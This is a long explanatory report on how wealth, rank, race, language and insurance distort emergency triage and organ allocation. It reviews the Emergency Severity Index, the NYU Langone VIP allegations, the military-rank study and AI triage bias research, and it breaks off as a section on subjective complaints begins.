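# How social standing distorts severity judgments in AI-assisted medical triage

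## How triage sorts patients by severity

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because they don't have enough beds and staff to treat everyone at once, and waiting harms some patients far more than others. A sprained ankle will be much the same after two hours, but a blocked coronary artery or a spreading blood infection will be worse. A nurse therefore sees each new patient for a few minutes, judges the patient's acuity (how urgently the patient needs care, going by clinical signs alone), and sends patients in by urgency rather than order of arrival.

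The nurse can undertriage a patient, assigning a less urgent level than the condition warrants, or overtriage, assigning a more urgent one. Undertriage harms the patient by delaying treatment. Overtriage harms other patients when the department is full. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, point out that it moves limited time and resources away from the people who most need them.

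A patient's wealth, rank or connections could affect three separate decisions: the acuity level, the order in which patients with the same level get a room, and the disposition, meaning where the patient goes. Patients may be sent to the emergency room, to a doctor's appointment or home, or, if they are already in hospital, to a ward or intensive care.

Staff have a good deal of freedom in ordering patients within a triage level, though this order gets less attention than the level itself. In *Disparities in emergency department prioritization and rooming of patients*, Lin, Argon and colleagues (2022) examined 15,781 visits to a large academic hospital in the south-eastern United States, all by patients at the middle level of a five-level scale. They note that there is little guidance for ranking such patients beyond first come, first served, and nurses at this hospital could use their discretion.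 In 1,612 visits (10.2%), the patient got a room at least 15 minutes before somebody who had entered the waiting room earlier. Some of these decisions surely had ordinary reasons, such as which type of room was free. Patients with eye complaints went ahead in 23% of their visits, compared with 8% for stomach and bowel complaints. Still, a department could assign every acuity level correctly and treat patients unequally when deciding who gets a room first.

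How urgently a patient needs care also does not always predict whether they will be admitted. A patient with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar may need treatment within minutes and then go home the same day. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) therefore warns nurses not to let a likely discharge lower a patient's triage level. This distinction also matters when researchers test software, because a tool that sends the right people to hospital may still rank their urgency wrongly once they are there.

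### The Emergency Severity Index, step by step

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the scale, published version 5 in 2023, but much of the research below concerns version 4. In both versions, the nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order.

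At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient immediately needs a life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube, defibrillation, a large volume of intravenous fluid or an emergency drug like adrenaline. A brain scan for a stroke does not count, even when it is urgent, because it is a diagnostic test. If the answer is yes, the patient is level 1 and the sorting ends.

Decision point B identifies patients who don't need an immediate life-saving intervention but could easily get worse. Chest pain that might be a heart attack, signs of a stroke, and a fever in someone on chemotherapy all qualify. So do new confusion, lethargy or disorientation, and severe pain or distress. These patients are assigned to level 2.

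Decision point B depends largely on the nurse's judgment. If a patient rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, the nurse must consider level 2 but doesn't have to assign it. A patient with a painful limb injury and good circulation can usually wait with ice and painkillers, but the same score from a kidney stone or a sickle cell crisis calls for level 2. The nurse is also supposed to check the patient's report of pain against what they observe, so they may believe some patients more readily than others. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses' accuracy at this step was about 43%.

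Patients who pass decision points A and B are presumed stable. At decision point C, the nurse predicts how many resources they will use before a doctor can decide where they go next. The nurse assigns level 3 for two or more resources, level 4 for one and level 5 for none. The count is of types of resource rather than individual tests, so a blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids, injected or nebulised drugs and specialist consultations count as resources, but tablets, prescriptions, splints and simple dressings do not. The prediction should not depend on the hospital, since a given complaint ought to need much the same work-up anywhere.

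Decision point D is a check on the vital signs, meant to catch people who look well and are not. For adults the limits are:

- a heart rate above 100 beats a minute
- a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute
- an oxygen saturation below 92%

Version 4 called these "danger zone" vital signs and advised the nurse to consider moving the patient up to level 2 if any of them crossed its limit. Version 5 calls them "high-risk" vital signs and instructs the nurse to reassess the acuity decision. Crossing a limit does not automatically change the level in either version. This discretion is useful because a patient with chronic lung disease may normally have low oxygen, and a patient on beta blockers, which slow the heart, may have a reassuring pulse while bleeding internally.

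### A case at the boundary

Suppose an adult comes in with moderate abdominal pain. The patient is alert, and nothing in the history points to an emergency. The nurse expects to need blood tests and a CT scan. The heart rate is 104, and the other vital signs are within their limits.

The answers at decision points A and B are no. At C, the patient is expected to need two resources, which places them at level 3. At D, their heart rate is four beats per minute over the limit, so the nurse has to decide whether to move them up to level 2.

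Our patient falls between two cases in the handbook. In the first, a 28-year-old with abdominal pain had her last period eight weeks ago and has a heart rate of 120, fast breathing and low blood pressure. She goes up to level 2 because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. In the second, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation has a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs, and she stays at level 3. Our patient looks more like the second. Yet in the same chapter the Emergency Nurses Association recommends moving a level 3 patient up if the vital signs remain out of range on reassessment, so a careful nurse could defend either level.

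For a level 2 patient, the nurse alerts the treatment area and tries to get a bed quickly. Level 3 patients often wait hours, as Hinson and colleagues describe. In choosing between the two levels, the nurse can legitimately consider factors such as the patient's age, medicines, chance of pregnancy and general appearance. An insurance card or a call from a board member is not a legitimate reason, but because no fixed rule governs the choice, either could change the decision without the nurse breaking any written instruction. This would be hard to detect from one chart, since both levels look reasonable.

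Non-clinical matters do affect triage levels. The Emergency Nurses Association says colleagues sometimes question a level, or press the nurse to lower it, because the department is crowded or short of staff, a practice it calls dangerous but not uncommon. It removed two questions from decision point B in version 5 partly because nurses had been scoring the supply of beds instead of the patient. An early mistake also tends to last, because under the current rules the level should change only if the patient's condition changes before a clinician sees them, and then only upwards.

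### Other scales, and what "validated" means

The Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, and the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale also have five levels, but they start from the complaint. A nurse using the Manchester system picks a flowchart for the presenting problem, then chooses the sign or symptom in it, called a "discriminator", that fixes the level. The Canadian scale is a list organised by presenting signs and symptoms. Neither relies on predicting the resources a patient will need as ESI does.

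The Canadian and Manchester scales also set a target wait for each level. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) lists the targets for levels 2 to 5 as 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes on the Canadian scale and 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes on the Manchester scale. ESI sets no target waits. A long wait at level 3 therefore breaches a target under the Canadian or Manchester scale but not under ESI, which makes unequal waiting harder to notice in a US department.

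Researchers call all these scales validated, and the word covers two quite different findings. One is reliability: do two people who see the same patient choose the same level? The usual measure is kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. If two nurses agree on 80% of patients and chance would have given them 50%, kappa is 0.6. Hinson and colleagues cite a range of 0.46 to 0.91 for ESI. For the Manchester system, *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* reports 0.55 to 0.78, based on 361 nurses' assessments of written cases. In *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage*, Howlett and Atkinson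 (2012) had a trained nurse re-score two months of charts at a Canadian emergency department. Kappa was about 0.60 in both months, and 14% and 16% of the original scores were inconsistent.

Some published kappas are probably too high, because many studies use a weighted version that treats a one-level disagreement as minor. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that this understates the most common disagreements, since few patients are at the extremes of the scale. The objection is serious here because a one-level disagreement, such as whether the patient with abdominal pain is level 2 or level 3, could mean hours of waiting.

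Researchers also test predictive validity, which is whether the patients placed in the urgent levels turn out to be the sick ones. Urgency has no gold standard, so they use stand-ins such as death soon after arrival or admission to intensive care. Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems. Among adults who went on to intensive care, the ESI and Manchester scales had placed between 58% and 88% in the urgent levels, depending on the study, and neither scale was clearly better. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies of ESI covering 510,777 patients. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the bad outcome whom triage had marked as urgent, was about 82% for both death and intensive care, so triage missed nearly one in five of these patients. The scale also marked as urgent about 30% of the patients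 who did not die, which matters less because triage is meant to have some people seen early who turn out to be fine.

Neither kind of validation would necessarily reveal an effect of social standing. Two nurses who share a prejudice will agree, and kappa will be high. Staff also decide who is admitted to intensive care, and standing could influence that decision too. Death is a less subjective measure, but it is rare. In the adult studies that Zachariasse and colleagues collected, an average of 0.2% of patients died in the emergency department.

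### How often nurses get the level right

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of ESI accuracy. It covers 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system. The researchers wrote rules to judge from the electronic record, in hindsight, whether each visit's level was right. A level 3 visit counted as undertriage if the patient later needed a critical intervention, such as ventilation or certain emergency drugs. A level 2 or 3 visit counted as overtriage if the patient used fewer than two types of resource.

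By these rules, nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, with undertriage in 3.3% and overtriage in 28.9%. Most of the undertriage was of doubtful clinical importance. The researchers called it meaningful in 57,794 visits, about 1.1% of the total.

The same paper contains a second, more worrying figure of about one third. Of the patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses had placed 65.9% in level 1 or 2 and the remaining 34% in levels 3 to 5. That 34% is a share of the critically ill, a small group, whereas the 32.2% is a share of all patients and consists mainly of people whom nurses ranked too high.

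Anyone quoting the study has to specify which third they mean. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, reports the result as roughly 33% of high-acuity cases (levels 1 and 2) being mistriaged. That is close to the second figure, which measures how often triage misses critically ill patients. It leaves out the first, so readers don't learn that across all visits, by far the most common error is rating patients as too urgent.

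The overtriage figure is probably too high. Level 2 does not depend on resources, but a suicidal patient whom the nurse rightly put at level 2 would count as an error if they needed no blood tests or scans. The records did not reliably capture specialist consultations and simple procedures, so the researchers left them out when counting resources. They acknowledge that pain, distress and confusion, which are proper reasons for a more urgent level, were also hard to capture.

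At a large hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, Hinson and colleagues compared the ESI level nurses assigned on arrival with a second level the treating doctor entered at the end of each visit, knowing by then what had happened to the patient. They grouped the five levels into high, moderate and low acuity. The nurse's score was inaccurate in 16,426 of 96,071 visits, or 17%. Of the patients nurses had placed in the low group, 18.4% belonged higher; of those in the moderate group, 5.8% belonged higher and 13.6% lower; of those in the high group, 8.7% belonged lower. Across all visits, that works out to roughly 9% undertriage and 8% overtriage.

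One study found nearly nine times as much overtriage as undertriage, and the other found about equal amounts. The nurses may have differed, but the definitions surely account for much of the gap. The Brazilian grouping doesn't count confusion between levels 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5, and a doctor's overall judgment is a more lenient standard than a count of resources. Sax and colleagues note that earlier estimates of ESI error ranged from 12% to 45%, depending on the definition. Anyone who claims that software beats human triage has to say which definition of error they applied to the humans.

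Much of this error has no obvious link to social standing. In Porto Alegre, patients with a heart rate below 50 had about two and a half times the odds of being placed in the moderate group when they belonged in the high one. The heart rate limits at decision point D cover only fast rates, though the Emergency Nurses Association lists a severely slow heart rate as an example of level 1. Patients aged 70 and over were also more likely to be rated less severe than they were. In California, the rate of undertriage differed threefold between hospitals in the same system. Errors also fall unevenly across social groups, but any such pattern has to be distinguished from a lot of other variation.

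### Software and status signals

A decision support tool is software that recommends a triage level or disposition, which a clinician can accept or override. These tools work in three ways.

The oldest tools are coded rules, in which programmers put a triage scale into software. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* (van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2008) studied a computerised Manchester system that nurses used for 16,735 children at two Dutch hospitals. The nurse chose the discriminators, the program calculated the level, and the nurse could overrule it. Such tools are still in use. *Interrater Agreement Between Paramedic CTAS Scores and an Electronic CTAS Tool* (Slatter, Nippak and colleagues, 2026) used a smartphone version of the Canadian scale to check paramedics' scores on 192,326 calls. Fixed rules don't take a patient's job or address into account unless somebody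 writes those in, but a person still decides what to enter. Among the 361 nurses in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, picking the right discriminator accounted for 77% of the variation in getting the level right, and picking the right flowchart for 16%. If a nurse believes one patient's account of severe pain and doubts another's, the program will calculate two different levels.

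Developers can also train a statistical model on records of many past visits instead of writing rules for it. The model finds which details at arrival were associated with a later outcome, such as admission to hospital or intensive care, and uses them to estimate the chance of that outcome for a new patient. Social standing can affect the estimate through the details, if they include something like insurance type, and through the outcomes, if staff treated past patients unequally.

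Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that read a description of a case and write an answer. Zhang, for example, gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the ESI criteria and a patient's complaint and vital signs, and asked for a level from 1 to 5 with a short justification. Because the input is ordinary prose, it can include anything someone chose to write down, such as the patient's private insurance, in the same form as the heart rate.

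A status signal is information about a person's wealth, rank, connections or social group that is not itself a clinical sign. Some signals come from the patient, such as clothes, manner of speaking, a job title or the mention of a friend on the hospital board. Others come from staff, as when a senior doctor calls ahead about a relative or a colleague at handover describes a patient as important or a nuisance. The institution's records contain still more, such as insurance, address, missed appointments or a note that the patient is a donor. Many of these signals are proxies, details such as a ZIP code that let a reader or a program infer standing without anyone stating it.

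The source of a signal about social standing affects who could keep it out of triage. A hospital can hide the insurance field from a triage program, but it cannot stop a patient from mentioning a job, and a colleague's phone call may leave no trace in the record.

Status signals can be hard to separate from clinical facts. One of the descriptions that Zhang added to cases was of an uninsured patient who reports delaying care because of the cost. Lack of insurance is a status signal, but the delay is clinically relevant, since an untreated infection is more dangerous on its fifth day than on its first. A nurse or a program that moves this patient up a level may be responding to poverty or to the delay, and the description gives no way to tell which. Other descriptions in the same set are less ambiguous, such as a steady daytime office job, which has no evident bearing on how soon someone with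 abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104 should see a doctor.

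## When wealth, rank and connections move patients ahead

Emergency department staff sometimes learn of a patient's status before the patient arrives. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that the Manhattan emergency room of NYU Langone Health, a large nonprofit hospital system, had for years put donors, politicians, trustees and their families ahead of other patients. Its reporters spoke to 45 medical workers who confirmed the basic story, according to Mediaite's *Scandalous Allegations in a New York Times Report*.

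Trustees had a dedicated phone number to call when they were on their way. Administrators then called or messaged the doctors on duty, and 30 doctors told the Times that they took these messages as requests for priority even when no one explicitly asked for it. Hot Air's *RHIP in the ER* (2022), a partisan blog post that quotes the Times at length, includes an August 2021 message telling colleagues to keep an eye out for a "VIP/trustee" who was coming. Some patients' charts also noted their status. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York hospital posted VIP status in patient EHRs* describes screenshots of records noting that a patient had donated or had ties to an executive. Schwab and Singh's *How Power Shapes Behavior* (2023) quotes a July 2020 note that read "Major trustee, please prioritize."

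Much of the dispute concerns Room 20, a large private room that the department was supposed to keep for very sick patients or those who needed isolation. Thirty-three workers told The Times they had seen VIPs get preferential treatment there. They said staff kept the room empty in September 2021 for Kenneth Langone, the billionaire donor the hospital is named after, who had stomach pain. The following spring, Senator Chuck Schumer's wife, who was feverish and short of breath, went into the room with her husband, and both got rapid Covid tests while sicker patients lay in the hallway. Ambulance workers also said that nurses discouraged them from bringing in homeless or drunk patients, many of whom went to Bellevue, a public hospital nearby.

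NYU Langone denies favouring anyone. It told Business Insider for *NYU's emergency room gave special treatment to donors and VIPs* (2022) that the allegations were distorted or fabricated and that some sources had an agenda. Fritz François, the chief of hospital operations, told the Times that the chart notes marked friends and family of all employees, including guards and housekeepers, so that colleagues could pay them a courtesy visit. He wrote that such patients "don't skip the triage process, don't jump any lines". Langone told the Times that he had never asked for special treatment. He and the hospital later told Mediaite that the paper had played down how ill he was. His chart for the 2021 visit records an intestinal infection with a toxin-producing strain of *E. coli*, which can be dangerous in old age. The Times stands by its article.

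There is fairly strong evidence that administrators flagged certain patients and that doctors felt pressure to act on the flags. Dozens of people described the same system, and eleven doctors said they had resigned over it. The evidence of harm is weaker. Nobody has published waiting times for VIPs and comparable patients. The article's closest example of harm is a patient whose resuscitation started late because a VIP was in the room. Mediaite points out that the resuscitation succeeded and that the article does not show the VIP got the room through favouritism.

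A later court case involving the department did not settle whether VIPs got priority. Kristin Carmody, a former vice chair of emergency medicine, sued after NYU dismissed her, and in 2023 a judge allowed her sex discrimination claims to go to trial, according to Pospis Law's *Doctor's Sex Discrimination Claims Survive Summary Judgment Against NYU* (2023). NYU said it had dismissed her for falsifying a patient record. Lee's courtroom report, *NYU Langone on Trial Accused of Retaliating Against Dr Carmody*, says the patient was a VIP. A jury found for NYU in April 2024, but Bloomberg Law's *NYU Scores Trial Win in Doctor's Sex Bias, Retaliation Suit* (2024) shows that the verdict concerned discrimination and retaliation, so the jury did not have to rule on VIP priority.

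### Military rank and the doctor's effort

Testimony of this kind cannot show how much difference social standing makes, because nobody knows how the same patient would have fared without that standing. A simple comparison of rich and poor patients doesn't help much either, since they also differ in age, illness, insurance and other things.

US military hospitals come closer to an experiment, because patients and doctors both hold ranks and chance largely decides who treats whom. After a nurse triages them, patients take the next open bed and get whichever doctor is on duty. They cannot ask for a particular one. All active-duty patients have the same insurance and pay nothing, and doctors earn a fixed salary, so they are paid no more for treating a colonel than for treating a private. Stephen Schwab and Manasvini Singh, the economists who quoted the trustee note, analysed 1.5 million of these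 doctor-patient pairings in *How power shapes behavior* (2024).

They compared patients of the same rank. Take two majors who come to the emergency department. One happens to get a captain, whom she outranks, and the other a lieutenant colonel, who outranks her. Any difference in their care cannot come from majors being older or sicker than privates, because both patients are majors. It could still come from the doctors, since captains have less experience and might order more tests for everybody. The analysis therefore also subtracts what doctors of each rank do on average. In simplified form:

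effort = β × (1 if the patient outranks the doctor, otherwise 0) + average for the patient's rank + average for the doctor's rank + adjustments for diagnosis, hospital, date, age, sex and race

The key number, β, is the extra effort doctors give patients who outrank them. Effort is measured in relative value units, which are used in billing and meant to reflect the time, skill and judgment a service takes.

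Doctors put 3.6% more effort into patients who outranked them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What military doctors can teach us about power in the United States*, which reports the published figures. They also used more tests, scans and procedures. The 2023 draft put the extra effort at 2.5%, but Schwab told Federal News Network that the increase in resources stayed at two to three, "maybe 4%" in every version of the analysis. Patients who outranked their doctors were also 15% less likely to enter hospital in the next 30 days. The draft gives this difference as 0.3 percentage points, so their risk was roughly 1.7% rather than 2%.

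In their draft, Schwab and Singh check the finding about effort in several ways. In 3,072 versions of the analysis with different adjustments, the estimate never overlapped zero. The finding also held when they compared the same doctor's work before and after that doctor's own promotion. When they kept only the busiest quarter of days, on which doctors have the least chance to pick their patients, the advantage of outranking the doctor grew. Among patients within a year of a promotion, doctors put 1% more effort into those who had just reached a rank than into those about to reach it, though doctors have no clinical reason to consider the promotion date.

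One weakness is that patients outranked their doctors in only 1.4% of visits, about 21,000, because military doctors are officers and 91% of the patients were enlisted. The evidence that higher-ranking patients had better health outcomes is also weaker than the evidence that doctors put more effort into treating them. In the draft's full sample, higher-ranking patients were no less likely to be admitted on the day or to return to the emergency department within a month. They were also prescribed opioids more often, which counted as a "resource" but is not obviously better care.

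Some of the extra effort for higher-ranking patients seems to have been diverted from lower-ranking ones. On days when a doctor saw at least one patient who outranked them, that doctor's other patients got 1.9% less effort, after allowing for how busy the day was. Their chance of either returning to the emergency department or being admitted to hospital within 30 days rose by 3.4%, or about 0.3 percentage points. "The effort has to come from somewhere," Schwab says in *Officers with Higher Rank Get Better Care than Those with Lower Ranks* (2024). This evidence is weaker, and Schwab and Singh call the result suggestive. The data show only that the patients came on the same day, so they may not have overlapped. In the draft, neither returns nor admissions rose by a statistically significant amount when counted separately.

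Doctors might give high-ranking patients more effort because those patients could make trouble, or simply because they respect them. Retired officers can no longer give orders, yet they continued to get extra effort for up to five years, which points towards respect. Organised requests seem to happen as well. In a text message that the draft reproduces, one doctor was told that a colonel was coming in and that staff should not keep him waiting, much like the messages about trustees in New York. White doctors gave Black patients less effort than white patients at every level of relative rank, and a Black patient who outranked a white doctor got about as much as a white patient who did not.

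The study measures what doctors did after the triage nurse had assigned an acuity level, and its design would hide any effect of rank on that level. Suppose nurses rated every colonel as more urgent than the condition warranted. Colonels would benefit equally whether they then saw a junior or a senior doctor, so the average for the patient's rank would absorb the difference and β would not change. The design would also hide any deference that doctors of all ranks show to colonels. The 3.6% is therefore only part of the effect rank might have, and it does not directly measure any effect on acuity scores.

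It is also hard to say how well the figure applies to civilian hospitals. Schwab and Singh think their estimate is a lower bound, because service members are young and healthy and the gap between rich and poor civilians may be wider than any gap in rank. That is plausible, but few civilians have their standing displayed on a uniform and entered in their medical record. Schwab told Army Times that it was good the effect was "not huge" (*Military doctors treat higher ranking patients better, study says*, 2024).

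### Donor organs out of order

An emergency nurse has to improvise much of the queue, but the United States waiting list for donor organs is far more formal, which makes it a useful test of whether a formal ranking keeps favouritism out. For each organ, a computer program ranks the compatible patients by criteria such as how sick they are, how long they have waited and how near they live. The nonprofit organ procurement organisation that recovered the organ must offer it to the first patient's doctor, then the second's, and so on until one accepts.

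Staff have increasingly departed from the list. Justin Wilkerson chairs the working group on the problem at the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets the allocation rules. His *AOOS Workgroup Update* (2025) puts out-of-sequence allocation at about 1% in 2019 and about 18% in 2024. The federal government launched a public dashboard to track it in August 2025. OPTN's board heard in April 2026 that early data showed a reduction since 2025, but the meeting summary gives no figure (OPTN, 2026).

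Procurement organisations usually bypass the waiting list through an "open offer", in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a 15-year-old boy who was first in line for an excellent kidney. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for 10 hours and could have lasted up to 48. It went by open offer to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

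Procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs that would otherwise go to waste, and this is believable for many kidneys. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* found that doctors had declined a third of the out-of-sequence kidneys at least 100 times before staff stopped following the list. But 4.5% of the placements followed no refusals, and the Times found that 37% of the kidneys placed this way in 2024 scored above average for quality. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* adds that the share of organs nobody used rose along with the practice. That rise weakens the defence but doesn't refute it, because procurement organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors over the same years, and those organs are harder to place by any method. According to OPTN, the federal health department has advised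 that a legal provision on avoiding waste lets transplant centres redirect an organ in some circumstances, but does not authorise procurement organisations to make out-of-sequence offers.

The evidence on who gains is incomplete. White patients make up 39% of the organ registry. According to the Times, they received 46% of transplants in the normal process and 50% when staff skipped the list. The Times also found gains for Asian patients, men, college graduates and candidates at larger hospitals. The kidney study also found gains for Asian patients, but its recipients were more often women than the people they overtook. The two analyses cover different organs and make different comparisons, so both may be right. In the kidney study, organs given out of order went disproportionately to high-volume centres and to centres whose waiting lists had more white and more educated patients.

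Neither set of findings shows that wealthy or well-connected individuals get organs early. Hospitals benefit most clearly. Ten current or former employees of Lifebanc, the organ procurement organisation in north-east Ohio, said that it steered organs to the Cleveland Clinic, where some of Lifebanc's senior leaders used to work. Lifebanc's chief executive said it makes such offers to centres it thinks likely to accept, and the clinic said it does not control allocation. A patient can thus benefit from a hospital's connections without having any of their own. Hospitals then choose among their patients, and at least 16 have kept private "hot lists" to do so. They have a reason to choose healthier people, because regulators and insurers watch how many recipients survive the first year. In recent years, 80% of all donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but the share was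 under 40% when staff skipped the waiting list.

The ranking program still placed the sick boy first, but staff bypassed it, often by phoning doctors directly so that the central system held no details of the offer. Some workers said they always entered "time constraints" as the reason, even when it was false. A hospital with a well-designed triage tool could have the same problem, and testing the tool alone would not reveal it.

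### The ethics of VIP priority

Hospitals can have good reasons for moving a prominent patient out of the waiting room that don't depend on the patient deserving better care. A famous person may attract onlookers and photographers, who slow the triage desk and bother others who are waiting. People nearby may also overhear the patient's symptoms and repeat them. Security can be another reason. Schumer's spokesperson told the Times that the senator's security protocol has him stay in a secure location when possible.

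These reasons support giving the patient a private room, but not sending a doctor sooner, since a senator can wait in a private room as long as other patients wait outside it. Further justification is needed for a rapid test, or for the orthopaedic specialist whom one NYU doctor found waiting for an executive's mother with hip pain. Quick treatment might be justified because it ends the disruption sooner. That seems fair on a quiet night when nobody sicker is waiting. In a full department, it makes other patients wait longer to prevent a disruption that staff could usually end with the private room alone.

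Renee Hsia, who researches emergency care at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Times that hospitals act as businesses and can earn far more from patients who are huge donors. Faster care for donors could be defended morally if their gifts pay for beds and nurses that save more lives than are lost to a short delay. That defense requires some reason to think the gifts depend on faster emergency care, and it puts other sick patients at risk without their consent and probably without their ever learning of it. It also fits badly with US emergency treatment law, which requires hospitals to screen everyone who comes, regardless of ability to pay.

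If triage exists to put the sickest first, no courtesy should make someone equally or more urgent wait longer. Giving a patient a private room can do this. Using an ordinary side room that would otherwise stand empty does little harm, provided staff will clear it for a sicker patient. But Room 20 was one of the places where the department treated its most acute emergencies, and holding it for a person still on the way makes it unavailable before anyone knows who else will come in.

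Langone told Mediaite that the hospital had never favoured a well-connected patient "at the expense or the risk of any other patient". He may believe this, but staff and patients would struggle to tell whether it is true. The military doctors probably did not notice that they were giving their other patients 1.9% less effort, and those patients had no way to notice either. Favouring a prominent patient is also likely to disadvantage others most when the department is crowded, which is when the prominent patient has most to gain.

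Moving a patient to a private room and raising their acuity level may both get them seen sooner, but only the second changes the recorded severity. None of the NYU episodes above involves a nurse changing a level. Suppose that the adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104 is a trustee, and an administrator has called ahead. The nurse could record level 3 and show the trustee to a side room. This may be unfair to the others at level 3, but the chart is accurate, and anyone who compares the arrival and rooming times can ask why this patient went first. Alternatively, the nurse could record level 2, which would put the trustee in competition for the next bed with people who may be having a heart attack. Because either level is defensible, the chart would not show that the call played a part. Anyone who later used the chart to train a triage model would take the 2 as a judgment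 about the patient's symptoms.

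## How nurses' scores and queues differ by race, language and insurance

Most research on social standing in triage concerns ordinary patients and uses three details that hospitals record for nearly everyone: race, primary language and insurance. Hospitals seldom record income. Insurance is the closest substitute, because Medicaid, a US public insurance programme, covers people on low incomes. Race and language are less reliable guides to income, but they also signal status directly because they mark patients as members of a social group.

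Direct evidence on income is thin. Sax and colleagues' study of Californian emergency departments used the deprivation of each patient's neighbourhood, based on 13 socioeconomic measures. The risk of undertriage rose by 3% with each standard deviation of deprivation, roughly the difference between an average neighbourhood and one more deprived than five in six. Studies that directly compare insurance and triage level can be very small. Goriel and Boutorwick (2026), in *Analysis of Insurance Type and Emergency Severity Index (ESI) Level*, observed one emergency department on one day. They calculated that they needed 167 patients to detect a medium-sized effect, but most of the differences found in bigger triage studies are much smaller than that.

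### Less urgent scores, heavier work-ups

*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 adult visits to seven hospitals in one network in the north-eastern United States. The study included only visits for five common complaints: chest pain, shortness of breath, abdominal pain, falls, and nausea or vomiting. This restriction makes it less likely that differences between groups arise simply because some groups bring more minor problems to the emergency department.

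For chest pain, the average ESI level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, where a higher number is less urgent. Nearly all the patients were at level 2 or 3, so for every hundred patients in each group, about seven more Black patients and 13 more Hispanic patients than White patients were at level 3 instead of level 2. Hispanic patients had less urgent average scores than White patients for all five complaints, and Black patients did for all but shortness of breath.

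Doctors, by contrast, did more work for Black and Hispanic patients with chest pain than for White patients with chest pain. Joseph and colleagues measured this work in relative value units, the billing units that Schwab and Singh used in the military study. Visits for chest pain averaged 3.55 units for White patients, 4.13 for Hispanic patients and 4.32 for Black patients. Among patients with chest pain whom nurses had placed at level 3, Black patients still got 28% more work than White patients.

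This combination suggests undertriage. If nurses hold everyone to one standard, the patients with chest pain they place at level 3 should need about the same care, on average, whatever their race. If the Black patients at level 3 need more, the most likely reason is that more of them should have been placed at level 2.

The inference has a weak point, though, because level 2 differs from level 3 in how much danger the patient is in, and relative value units measure that only indirectly. Level 3 has no upper limit on resources, so a patient can need many tests and still belong there.

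Doctors may also order more tests for reasons other than illness. Patients whose primary language was not English had slightly less urgent scores for chest pain (2.62 against 2.59) but much heavier work-ups (4.38 units against 3.70). Joseph and colleagues suggest that a hurried nurse may skip the interpreter or cut the interview short and miss something important, while a doctor who cannot take a good history may order scans to compensate. That would produce less urgent scores and heavier work-ups even if nobody thought less of the patient. It could explain part of the figures for Hispanic patients, only about half of whom spoke English as their primary language. It explains much less of the figures for Black patients, because 89% of them did.

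*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers the same five complaints at a single Boston teaching hospital. The gap in scores was larger than in the later study; for chest pain, White patients averaged 2.33 and Black patients 2.49. But White patients also got the heavier work-ups, 3.56 units against 3.35. This could mean that the White patients really were sicker, or equally that the doctors shared whatever bias the nurses had. The gap in scores appeared in both studies, but only the later one provides evidence that the scores were wrong.

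Sax and colleagues offer a better check, because they judged undertriage by the critical interventions that patients later needed. They also adjusted for vital signs, chronic illness, age and hospital. Black patients had an 18% higher risk of undertriage than White patients. The absolute difference is small. Before adjustment, undertriage occurred in about 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by White patients. Hispanic patients had a 1% higher risk than White patients, which was not a statistically significant difference. Patients whose primary language was not English had a 5% lower risk than those who primarily spoke English.

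The evidence that nurses underrate the severity of Black patients' conditions is fairly consistent, but the evidence on language is mixed. The effect of language may depend on how easily nurses at a given hospital can get an interpreter, which none of these studies measured.

Black patients in California also had a 5% higher risk of overtriage. Since errors rose in both directions, nurses seem to have judged Black patients less accurately in general. Simply discounting their symptoms should have raised undertriage and lowered overtriage. However, the researchers inferred overtriage from low resource use, so if doctors ordered too few tests for some Black patients, a correct triage level would look too high.

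### Pain, breathlessness and the benefit of the doubt

If nurses' judgment produces these gaps, the gaps should be widest where triage depends most on that judgment. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak et al., 2023) tested this using 297,355 adult visits to an urban teaching hospital. The hospital did not yet use ESI. Its triage nurses sent patients to treatment areas by acuity, and the researchers looked at who went straight to the high-acuity area.

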